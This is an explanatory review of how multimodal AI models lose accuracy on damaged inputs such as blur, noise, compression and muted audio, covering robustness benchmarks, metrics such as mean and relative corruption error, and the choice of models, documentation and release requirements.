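# Choosing, documenting and releasing multimodal AI models that differ in their sensitivity to damaged inputs

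## Damaged inputs, how robustness is measured, and the three decisions

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in more than one kind of input, such as images, sound and text, and combines them to produce an answer or an action. In ordinary use those inputs are often poor. Photographs come out dark or blurred, video arrives heavily compressed, microphones cut out, and people mistype questions. Researchers call this damage corruption, and it usually lowers a model's accuracy. The size of the drop depends on both the model and the damage, so two models with similar scores on good images may score very differently on bad ones. Anyone who builds or buys such a model must decide which one to choose, what its documentation should tell users about poor inputs, and whether a bad result on damaged inputs should block its release.

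### What goes into a multimodal model

Vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text, are the most familiar multimodal models. Most of them cut the image into small square patches. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes how this works in LLaVA-1.5, an open model. Software pads the picture to a square and shrinks it to 336 × 336 pixels. An image encoder turns that into a 24 × 24 grid of patches, and a small network converts each patch into a vector that the language model can process alongside the words of the question. These 576 vectors are all that the language model receives of the picture. InternVL3.5 starts from 448 × 448 pixels but merges neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 vectors.

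Omni-modal models also take in sound, usually through a separate encoder. According to *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026), Google DeepMind's Gemma 3n uses one network for images and another, derived from a speech model, for audio, while Qwen 2.5 Omni processes audio with a modified version of the speech recogniser Whisper. Blur and background chatter therefore pass through different encoders, and a model can be robust to one but sensitive to the other.

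In driving and robotics, the output is a movement. A vision-language-action model for driving builds on a vision-language model and plans the car's path. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares such models mainly on NAVSIM, where the path covers the next four seconds. Robots built around a vision-language model inherit its weaknesses, as *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) points out, and they work where lighting shifts and sensors are noisy.

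### Where the damage comes from

Some damage starts in the sensor or in the air in front of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give an everyday cause for most of the corruptions they study. Low light produces grainy noise, a moving camera produces motion blur, and ice crystals on a lens produce frost. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator was investigating nine crashes of Teslas running self-driving software in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view, as the Chinese outlet 快科技 reported in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). Common causes of damage to audio include street noise, wind and other people's conversation.

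People also damage inputs when they hold the camera or type the question. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) examines pictures of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. Sighted people could recognise the products in the examples shown, a can of soup or a tube of skin cream, but blur, bad framing and rotation made them hard for vision-language models to identify.

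A less obvious source of damage is the software between the camera and the model. Commercial services shrink large images before the model processes them. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a 3840 × 2160 pixel photograph shrinks to 1456 × 819 on its standard tier and to 2576 × 1449 on its newer models. OpenAI lets customers set the level of detail, and at the "low" setting its model GPT-6 Astra works from an image that fits within 512 × 512 pixels. Small print can easily become illegible at that size. Anthropic also warns about repeated JPEG compression, rotated images and images under 200 pixels, and advises customers to inspect the images their software actually sends.

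Resizing interacts with other kinds of damage, which affects how to read almost any test result. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) applied the same levels of blur and noise to LLaVA-1.5 and two similar models, either on the full-size image or after shrinking it to 336 or 224 pixels. Damage to the full-size image hardly changed the rate at which the image determined the model's answer. When the damage came after shrinking, that rate fell to between 0.34 and 0.37 at the strongest blur. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so a fine blur or grain largely disappears along with the detail. Shrinking can also do harm that no later step repairs. *Loud and Clear* (2026) reduced document pages to an intermediate size before bringing them to a fixed final size, and accuracy was lower when the intermediate size was smaller, although the model received the same number of patches.

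A benchmark that reports a level of blur without saying at which stage it applied the blur therefore doesn't fully specify the damage. Fu and colleagues damage the raw camera image before any model processes it. Every model then starts from the same damaged photograph, but the damage that remains may differ once each model has resized it.

Nobody designs this damage to fool a particular model, unlike an adversarial attack, in which someone searches for the small distortion that harms that model most. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast a model's average performance on the corruptions it is likely to encounter with its worst performance on all the small distortions an attacker could tailor to it.

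### From ImageNet-C to multimodal tests

Earlier studies of blur and noise each chose their own distortions, so researchers could change the test or report results selectively. To provide a common set, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs already used to compare image classifiers. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital) and applied each at five strengths, called severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of one clean test set. Each damaged image keeps its original label and nothing else about the test changes, so any loss of accuracy is due to the damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to measure how a network copes with damage that is new to it.

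Researchers have tested multimodal models with largely the same method. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, reused the image corruptions with small additions and devised 16 ways of altering text, including keyboard typos and the scanning errors that turn "orange" into "0range". Changing enough words in a sentence changes its meaning, so the original answer is no longer correct, a problem that mild blur mostly avoids in images. Their program therefore compared the meaning of each damaged sentence with that of the original and tried again if the two differed too much.

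Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty with sound and video in *Modality Fault Lines*. Their benchmark, SCEval, applies 14 corruptions to text, images and audio, such as shuffled words, hidden regions of the picture and muted stretches of soundtrack. Human annotators checked the damaged images and recordings and kept 16,049 of 19,944. They rejected the rest, about a fifth, because a person could no longer easily interpret them, and a model's failure on those would have shown very little.

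Researchers have also differed on what counts as a good result. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, extended the tests to speech and covered more than 100 models, but they scored self-consistency, meaning how well the output for a damaged input matches the clean input or the model's output for it. As they acknowledge, a model that writes equally poor captions every time can score well when the comparison is only between outputs. Most later work measures accuracy. By 2026 Saxena and colleagues had assembled 49 kinds of image damage in 133 settings, including watermarks and crude enlargement as well as the usual fog and noise, and *RoboStressBench* (2026) had applied this kind of testing to robot scenes. Researchers had also begun using ImageNet-C-style suites to check new training methods, as in *Latent Denoising Improves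 Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026).

### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of test items that a model answers correctly when the inputs are undamaged. Write $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}$ for it, and $\mathrm{Acc}_{c,s}$ for the accuracy on the same items under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The drop is the difference between them, in percentage points:

$$\Delta_{c,s} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{c,s}$$

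The complete list of a model's accuracies under each corruption and severity is its robustness profile. A profile can run to more than a hundred numbers, and most of the remaining measures are ways of boiling it down. The worst-case drop keeps only the largest loss:

$$\text{worst-case drop} = \max_{c,s}\, \Delta_{c,s}$$

Mean corruption error takes an average, with an adjustment for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. It works with error rates, $E = 1 - \mathrm{Acc}$. For each corruption it adds up the model's error rates over the severities and divides by the same sum for a reference model. It then averages over the $n$ corruptions:

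$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{c,s}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{c,s}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \mathrm{CE}_c$$

A lower score is better, and 100 percent means the model makes as many errors as the reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an early neural network for image recognition, as the reference, but said any baseline would work. Saxena and colleagues use the model in their comparison with the lowest accuracy on undamaged inputs, which is a different model for each of their two question sets.

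A multimodal test has one complication that ImageNet-C did not. Many questions about a picture have answers that a model can guess from the wording alone. Saxena and colleagues therefore run every model once with the image removed, which gives $\mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}$, and treat the accuracy that the image adds as the amount at stake. Relative corruption error is the drop as a share of that amount:

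$$\mathrm{RCE}_{c,s} = \frac{\Delta_{c,s}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\varnothing}} \times 100\%$$

At 100 percent, the damage cancels the whole benefit of having an image. Above 100 percent, the model would score higher with no image, and a negative value means the damage raised its score.

The name is easily confused with the 2019 paper's "Relative CE", which divides the model's rise in errors under corruption by AlexNet's rise and involves no test without the image. Qiu and colleagues use another relative score, which divides the drop by clean accuracy. *ChEF* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a general evaluation framework for multimodal models, subtracts the accuracy of random guessing from both the clean and the damaged score, then divides the damaged result by the clean one. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret a percentage labelled "relative robustness".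 Driving tasks have no single right answer, so Fu and colleagues measure the plain drop in a driving score between 0 and 100.

### Two models, worked through

This example uses two invented models, tested under blur and noise at one severity each. Model A scores 90 on clean images, 60 under blur and 85 under noise. Model B scores 86, 78 and 80. The reference model gets 50 percent of items wrong under blur and 25 percent wrong under noise. Without the image, A and B both score 40.

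| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 | 86 |
| Drop under blur | 30 | 8 |
| Drop under noise | 5 | 6 |
| Worst-case drop | 30 | 8 |
| Corruption error, blur | 40/50 = 80% | 22/50 = 44% |
| Corruption error, noise | 15/25 = 60% | 20/25 = 80% |
| Mean corruption error | 70% | 62% |
| Relative corruption error, blur | 30/50 = 60% | 8/46 ≈ 17% |
| Relative corruption error, noise | 5/50 = 10% | 6/46 ≈ 13% |

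A leads on clean images and under noise, but B leads under blur, which is a rank reversal. B is modestly ahead on mean corruption error and far ahead on relative corruption error, at about 15 percent against 35 when averaged over blur and noise. Its lead is smaller on mean corruption error because that measure includes mistakes a model would have made on clean images, and A makes fewer of those. Relative corruption error counts only the increase in error caused by the damage.

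The choice of reference can change which model scores better. Suppose the reference erred on 80 percent of items under blur and 20 percent under noise. Mean corruption error would then be 62.5 percent for A and about 64 percent for B, putting A ahead although neither model has changed. This happens because dividing by the reference's errors gives less weight to the types of damage that the reference handles badly.

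Relative corruption error has a weakness too, because it divides the drop in score by the number of points the image adds, which can differ greatly between benchmarks. Saxena and colleagues found that the image added 46.7 points on average on MMBench, whose questions mostly require looking at the picture, but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, which relies on reasoning and subject knowledge. A five-point drop is therefore about 11 percent of the image's contribution on MMBench and 42 percent on MMMU-Pro.

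Drops can also make a model look better than it is. A model that scored 50 on everything, clean or damaged, would have a worst-case drop of zero but be of little use. A floor, the minimum accuracy a model must reach under every listed condition, avoids this problem because it applies to the accuracy itself. With a floor of 75, B passes and A fails on blur.

Saxena and colleagues suggest using mean corruption error to rank models, relative corruption error to set aside what a model can guess from the text, and the worst-case drop, together with a severe-failure rate, to judge the risk of a deployment. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. A passes that threshold in one of two settings and B in neither, since B's 8-point loss under blur is just below its threshold of 8.6 points.

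None of these measures accounts for how often each kind of damage occurs. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as expected accuracy over corruptions drawn at their real-world frequency, but their score weights all 15 corruptions equally. Frost therefore counts as much as JPEG compression, which is plainly wrong for an indoor camera. A system's deployment mix is the share of its inputs in use that are clean and the share that have each kind of damage. This mix differs from one use to the next.

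### Who decides what

The developer trains the model, which produces many saved versions, or checkpoints, and chooses one to release. This choice can affect robustness as well as clean accuracy. Fu and colleagues found that a final stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a driving model by rewarding good plans, raised clean scores, but its effect on robustness varied with the method. The developer also writes the model card, or the system card for a larger system, which states the intended use, test results and limits.

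The deployer chooses among released models for a particular use and puts the chosen model into a product or service. It seldom has a say in the training, but it knows, or can find out, what inputs its cameras and customers produce, and it controls some of the damage through its compression and resizing settings. OpenAI tells customers that its vision models can misread rotated images and small text, and leaves them to design their applications around those limits. A carmaker that trains its own driving model is both developer and deployer.

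Developers and deployers face three decisions between them. One is which model to choose. Some would choose the model that performs best on clean inputs. Others would base the choice on the conditions of use, as represented by the deployment mix. A third group would rely on the system around the model for robustness, such as software that rejects a blurred photograph and asks for a new one.

The documentation can give anything from a single average score to the full robustness profile. It may also state operating conditions, meaning the range of input quality within which the provider says the tested performance holds.

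The last decision is whether robustness should be a release requirement, meaning that a model or product may not be released unless it achieves a minimum result on a robustness test. A law, an industry standard or the developer's own policy could set this requirement. Opponents would instead have the developer publish the results and let deployers judge them.

Much of the disagreement is about facts that tests can at least partly settle. If accuracy on clean inputs reliably predicted how models rank on damaged ones, choosing a model would be easy and there would be little to document. If synthetic blur and fog did not predict failures in real use, a release requirement based on them would hold back the wrong models. A test can bind only developers and deployers who can afford to run it precisely enough to tell an A from a B.

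## How the same damage affects current models differently

Current models differ much as the invented A and B do, but they also share some weaknesses. The broadest evidence on images comes from VLM-RobustBench, the benchmark by Saxena and colleagues that supplied several of the measures above. Its March 2026 version covers 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3). A later version, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and its main findings are the same. The figures below for individual families and models come from the March version.

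### Shared and separate weaknesses in images

Each model answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, about a fifth of each set. Of the 49 corruptions, 42 come in three severities. The other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have only one level. Including one run with undamaged images and one without images, every model answered each set of questions 135 times. Each picture had a fixed random seed, so all models received the same damage. The main comparison uses nine models that had to reply with a single letter. Results for two Qwen models that reason at length before answering appear separately.

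These are the average drops on MMBench at the highest severity, in percentage points:

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | Molmo2 | Gemma 3 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (the grain of a dark photograph) | 5.1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| Pixelation | 6.1 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Downsampling (shrinking) | 4.9 | 6.7 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| Zoom blur | 10.9 | 9.7 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 25.3 | 24.7 | 23.5 | 26.3 |
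| Upsampling (enlarging) | 28.7 | 33.5 | 32.1 | 30.6 |

Grain lowers accuracy more than twice as much for Gemma and InternVL as for Qwen and Molmo. The gap between Gemma and Qwen is about 68 of the 869 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the Gemma column is a single model and the other columns are averages of only two or three, which is weak evidence for any claim about model families.

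The families hardly differ in the last two rows. Elastic distortion stretches and bends parts of the picture. Strong upsampling was the worst corruption on MMBench for all 11 models, with drops between 26.3 and 33.9 points. This is strange because enlarging a picture doesn't in itself remove anything from it. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to artefacts of interpolation, which fills in the new pixels. Whatever the cause, a deployer whose software enlarges images this way would gain little by switching between these models, whereas one with cameras in dim rooms might gain a good deal.

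Parameter count is a poor predictor of how damaged inputs affect a model. On MMBench, the smallest and largest Qwen models both had severe failures, meaning losses of more than a tenth of clean accuracy, in 3.8 percent of settings. For the three InternVL models, the rate was 9.8, 8.3 and 9.0 percent from smallest to largest.

Some of the on-off changes were surprisingly harmful. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9. I would give the flips somewhat less weight as evidence of fragility, because mirroring changes the right answer to any question about left and right, while the benchmark still uses the old answer.

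### Pictures, sound and text together

SCEval, the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, extends the comparison to models that also process audio. It tests 14 models on 273 questions about video clips and pictures with sound. Six of the models are versions of Google's Gemini, and the other eight include several from Qwen. On clean inputs, the models score between 64.2 and 84.2 percent.

At the highest severity, dropping words from the text lowers every model's score by a similar amount, between 9.5 and 13.6 points. The effect of heavy visual noise varies far more between models. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus loses 3.3 points, falling from 73.6 to 70.4 percent, while Gemini 3.5 Flash loses 15.6, falling from 78.4 to 62.8. Gemini therefore goes from leading Qwen by 4.8 points to trailing it by 7.6. Lower resolution, defocus and distorted sound have little effect on any of the 14 models.

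The human checks help to show which of these results are reliable. Annotators rejected only about 2 percent of the noisy pictures as unreadable, so the comparison under noise covers nearly the whole set. They rejected 83 percent of the pictures with the most heavily hidden regions. The remaining pictures are probably the easier ones, so Kang and colleagues treat the losses there as a lower bound. On items where the original answer was still defensible, the worst visual corruption lowered the models' scores by 11.0 points and human annotators' scores by only 2.2.

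SCEval also suggests that a model's brand is an unreliable guide to its sensitivity. Under heavy noise, Qwen's omni-modal models lose between 3.3 and 15.5 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash loses more than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which loses 11.9 points, so deployers can't assume that test results for one version apply to its successor.

### Visible severity and difficulty

A picture that looks worse is not always harder for a model. In VLM-RobustBench, strong JPEG compression lowered MMBench scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen models and 0.6 for the InternVL models. Mild glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels as frosted glass would, lowered them by 7.0 and 9.8 points.

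Glass blur did less harm as its severity rose, with the Qwen models losing 7.0, then 5.6, then 4.1 points. Saxena and colleagues list only the width of the blur as changing between severity levels. A wider blur may smooth over the shuffled pixels, which would make the "mild" setting harder for the models even though it looks milder to people.

Their more general figure is less convincing. They found that the drop in score failed to grow with every step in severity for 30 percent of model and corruption pairs on MMBench and 56 percent on MMMU-Pro. But a single question can produce an exception, and most mild corruptions lower the score by a point or less, so many of these cases could be chance. They fixed the random seeds, which removes the randomness in the damage but not in the choice of questions.

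*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) provides better evidence from a pilot study of how well models read and reason about text in images. The study adjusted 18 corruptions to the same four levels of LPIPS, a neural-network measure of how different two images look. At equal LPIPS, pixelation reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 46 percent relative to clean images, and glass blur by 45 percent. Gaussian noise reduced it by 12 percent, fog by 4 and frost by 2. The pilot had only 100 questions and six models, but differences this large are clear even without precise estimates. The effect of one corruption at "severity 3" therefore can't be used to predict the effect of another at "severity 3".

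### The task changes the profile

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (Qiu, Kan and colleagues, 2025) presents MLLM-IC, a benchmark that tests 34 capabilities under each of 40 kinds of image damage. On a reduced set with 50 questions per capability, 11 models averaged 65.0 percent on clean images, 55.1 under blur, 56.2 under compression and 63.9 under geometric changes. The models are old by now, but the results show that which of two models does better can depend on the kind of damage. GPT-4o scored higher than the much smaller LLaVA-1.5 under noise (63.9 to 60.2) but lower under blur (53.6 to 58.1).

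The same damage also hurts some abilities more than others. Qiu, Kan and colleagues report that going from the weakest to the strongest blur cut DeepSeek-VL's accuracy by 25 percent on recognising objects and their parts, and by 17 percent on judging where things are. Geometric changes barely affected its understanding of the scene as a whole.

Two of these results seem to contradict VLM-RobustBench, where compression was nearly harmless and the abstract calls the models "spatially fragile". The disagreement over geometry comes mostly from how the benchmarks label damage. MLLM-IC counts a change as geometric if it moves the whole picture in one consistent way, and puts local warping under changes of shape, which lowered accuracy to 59.3. In VLM-RobustBench, too, rotation, shear and perspective are not among the five most harmful strong corruptions on MMBench for any of the nine models. The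 models are fragile to damage that scrambles or resamples small areas of the image. MLLM-IC may also have compressed images more heavily, since it divides the full range of any setting with fixed limits into five levels, while VLM-RobustBench stops at JPEG quality 20.

Damage lowers models' accuracy more on charts and tables than on ordinary documents. OCR-Robust, the main benchmark of Cheng and colleagues, has 482 questions on documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material, and 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams. For each of 18 systems, they divided the lowest accuracy under any of 15 damaged settings by clean accuracy. This ratio averaged 0.83 on the document group and 0.68 on the chart group. One of the most harmful corruptions was a colour shift that moves the red, green and blue layers of the picture a few pixels apart. At its strongest, it made several models lose more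 than 40 percent of their clean accuracy on charts and tables. Cheng and colleagues chose their five corruptions partly because these lowered accuracy and affected models differently, so the gaps between models are probably wider than a random selection of damage would give.

Reasoning at length before answering raises accuracy on clean inputs, but damage reduces the gain. On MMMU-Pro, the standard Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.2 percent and its reasoning version 50.0. Under strong upsampling they scored 26.3 and 26.9, so a deployer would have done about as well with the standard version. On the charts and tables of OCR-Robust, the two versions scored 49.4 and 78.2 on clean inputs and about 31 and 49 in their worst settings, so reasoning still helped a lot. The reasoning version's score dropped more than the standard version's on both benchmarks.

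### Two kinds of damage at once

Real inputs often have several things wrong with them. If the harms simply added up, a model that lost 10 points to missing words and 8 to noise would lose 18 to both. Kang and colleagues tested this on four models by damaging text, picture and sound in combination. The table compares the average accuracy they measured with what adding up the separate drops would predict:

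| Model | Clean | Text and picture: predicted | Text and picture: measured | All three: predicted | All three: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 69.2 | 76.7 | 68.0 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 | 59.9 | 71.4 | 54.1 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 56.5 | 68.2 |

Measured accuracy is always higher than the sum predicts. Part of the reason is arithmetic, since a model can't lose the same question twice.

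The size of the effect is doubtful, though. Three of the four models did better with all three inputs damaged than with only text and picture damaged, and muting the soundtrack is very unlikely to have helped them. The remaining questions were probably easier, because the annotators rejected many muted clips as unintelligible. For text and picture alone, the difference between prediction and measurement is statistically clear only for Gemini 3 Flash. Even that result is odd, because the model scored 67.4 percent with words heavily dropped and 71.4 percent when heavy noise also covered the picture.

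Kang and colleagues also point out that when the picture was very noisy, all 14 models did slightly worse with mildly damaged text than with badly damaged text, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Perhaps a model relies too heavily on text that looks almost intact. The researchers leave the mechanism open, which seems right given the other irregularities in these combined tests.

Damage can also compound. Cheng and colleagues applied ten pairs of corruptions to GPT-5.1 on their document questions. Pixelation and snow together lowered its score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate drops. The combined drop for colour shift and snow was close to the sum, and for several pairs with glass blur or elastic distortion it was smaller. This was a small test of one model at one severity, but it is enough to rule out a general formula for predicting combined effects from separate ones. A deployer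 who expects images that are both dim and heavily compressed has to test that pair.

### Changes that accuracy hides

A drop in accuracy understates how many results change, because some wrong answers become right. On MMBench, mild corruptions turned 1.8 percent of answers from right to wrong and 1.1 percent from wrong to right, so 2.9 percent of results changed but the average loss was only 0.7 points.

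Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a benchmark called Bench-C to study how image damage changes models' answers. They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions and kept 849, favouring those on which three small models changed their answers as the damage increased. They then tested 13 models under 19 corruptions at five severities. Across all pairs of clean and damaged images, 12.0 percent of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 7.2 points, although 16.9 percent of answers had changed between right and wrong. Because the benchmark favours questions on which answers are unstable, these rates don't measure how common such changes are in ordinary use.

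Models that lose similar amounts of accuracy can differ in how often their answers change. Idefics3 lost 9.4 points and DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 8.9, but Idefics3 gave a different answer 29 percent of the time and DeepSeek 20 percent. For a service that needs the same reading from two photographs of the same form, that gap matters more than the half-point difference in accuracy loss.

Bench-C also records how much probability a model puts on each option. Let $p_k$ be the probability of option $k$. The mismatch between confidence and correctness is

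$$C = \left|\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{top answer is correct}\} - \max_k p_k\,\right|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer held with probability 0.9 has a mismatch of 0.1. If blur lowers that probability to 0.6, the mismatch rises to 0.4, although the answer and the accuracy stay the same. Sui and colleagues combine the change in mismatch, $\Delta C$, with the change in how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options, $\Delta S$, in a Robustness Alignment Score:

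$$\mathrm{RAS} = -\Delta C - [\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+ - [\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+$$

Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. The second term penalises a model that becomes more certain as its confidence becomes less justified. The third reduces the credit for an improvement accompanied by more uncertainty. mPLUG-Owl3 had the best score, but Falcon2 had the smallest drop in accuracy.

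The damage has a small but real effect on answers that stay correct, raising their mismatch by 0.019 on average. Most of the harm still shows up as wrong answers. The results are more worrying in SCEval, where Kang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly confident in 11.5 percent of its errors on clean inputs, and in 28.0 percent under the worst combination of damaged text, picture and sound. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the share rose from 23.4 to 35.2 percent.

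*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models sometimes do better on degraded images. In Bench-C, stronger damage moved more of the originally wrong answers towards the right one, while doing greater harm to answers that had been right. Sui and colleagues read this as instability, and I see little reason to call it an improvement. In VLM-RobustBench, the average gains from mild damage were under half a point.

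### Why the profiles differ

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from the way models cut images into patches. During training, an image encoder learns what patches normally look like. Glass blur, elastic distortion and resampling disturb the arrangement of pixels inside each patch, whereas darkening or compressing the picture mostly preserves that arrangement. The results fit their hypothesis, but they did not test it by changing the patch size or the type of encoder. The hypothesis is also better at explaining the failures that models share than the differences between them.

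A competing explanation is that damage harms performance when it destroys fine detail. Sui and colleagues found that blur was the group of corruptions most harmful to answers that had been correct. They suspect this is because blur removes contours and small print, but stress that their finding doesn't prove a mechanism. The fragility of charts also fits this explanation. Glass blur is slight evidence against it as a complete explanation, because models did better with a wider blur, which should destroy more detail.

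Input resolution matters to some extent. In the LLaVA-1.5 experiment described earlier, the same blur did far more harm when applied after the image was shrunk than before, which shows that resizing affects how much of the damage reaches the model. But Saxena and colleagues compared finished models, each with its own resizing, so their results can't show how much of the gap between InternVL and Qwen resizing explains. How commercial services process their inputs is also unknown. Kang and colleagues sent every model the same video frames but couldn't see what Google's servers did with them.

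These comparisons provide the least evidence about training data, though it is the explanation most people would think of first. Models that have seen few upside-down pictures would plausibly do badly on them, and Saxena and colleagues recommend training on flipped, warped and resampled images. Isolating the effect would require training the same model with and without such images, whereas Qwen and Gemma differ in their data, encoders and much else.

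The influence of language priors, or what a model can guess from the words alone, is easier to measure because the models were also run without images. A model that barely uses the image loses little accuracy when the image is damaged. On MMMU-Pro, adding the image raised the scores of the three standard Qwen models by 7.1, 11.4 and 17.0 points, from smallest to largest, and their worst-case drops were 7.4, 9.0 and 14.5 points. The larger models' greater sensitivity here is partly a sign that they use the image more.

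In SCEval, however, language priors don't explain the gap under noise between Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, because the two models depended on the picture equally. Without it, Gemini scored 62.8 percent and Qwen 58.1, and a clean picture raised each score by about 15.5 points. Heavy noise brought Gemini back down to 62.8, its score without a picture, while Qwen kept about four fifths of the gain. Qwen could still get more from a noisy picture, and the cause could be the encoder, the resizing or the training. A test that records only answers can't show which.

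## The view that the model strongest on clean inputs is the right choice

The simplest way to choose among models with such different profiles is to take the one with the highest clean accuracy. People who choose this way can accept that models differ under noise and blur, but they argue that a buyer can learn most of what matters about damaged inputs from clean accuracy, and that the rest is rarely worth measuring.

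Researchers seldom defend this rule outright, and it exists mostly as a practice. Kang and colleagues, who reject it, call clean benchmarks "the default proof of progress" for omni-modal models. Anyone who ranks models on a leaderboard by their average score on ordinary benchmarks applies the rule. So does a company that buys from the top of the list, whether or not it has considered damaged inputs such as blurred photographs.

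### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence for the rule comes from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under distribution shift, meaning on data that differ from their training data. They focused mainly on unaltered photographs. One test set, ImageNetV2, contains new pictures of the same kinds of things, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Another, ObjectNet, shows objects against random backgrounds and from varied viewpoints.

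The models were less accurate on the new pictures but mostly kept the same ranking. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on each new test against clean accuracy, and the 78 models with ordinary training lay close to a line. The fit had an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where 1 is a perfect fit. The relationship is linear on a logit scale, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent.

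Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to find out how far the pattern extends. Some of their results:

| Training data | Shifted test | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
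| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.881 with ImageNet pretraining, 0.536 without |

Changing a network's settings, training it for longer or adding more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it.

Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why the order might survive. Picture two classes of images as two round clouds of points, which a linear classifier separates with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also pushes them in a random direction. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

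$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

The random push adds almost nothing to a classifier's score because, in a space with very many dimensions, it is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the direction the classifier uses. Every classifier's score also shrinks by the same factor, so the better classifier remains better.

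The argument fails if the damage changes the shape of the data distribution. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas Gaussian noise spreads equally in all of them. A classifier that relies on directions in which clean images hardly vary therefore loses more accuracy than other classifiers. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images, and the R² of the linear fit between clean and noisy accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Sensor noise is unlikely to match the images in this way. On ImageNet-C, however, the relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy was closer to linear for every corruption than on the CIFAR version.

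### Effective robustness

The line provides a way to separate robustness from accuracy in general. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as whatever it achieves beyond that prediction:

$$\rho = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shift}} - \beta(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}})$$

Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80 percent on clean data to 75 percent on shifted data, and another that falls from 90 to 76. Suppose the line predicts shifted accuracies of 68 percent for the first and 79 percent for the second. Their effective robustness is then +7 and −3 points, so Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust. But the second is still one point more accurate on the shifted data and ten points more accurate on clean data.

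A supporter of the clean-accuracy rule would choose the second model, because robustness helps users only by giving them more correct answers. The second model stays ahead as long as its advantage in predicted accuracy (here 11 points) is bigger than its disadvantage in effective robustness (10 points).

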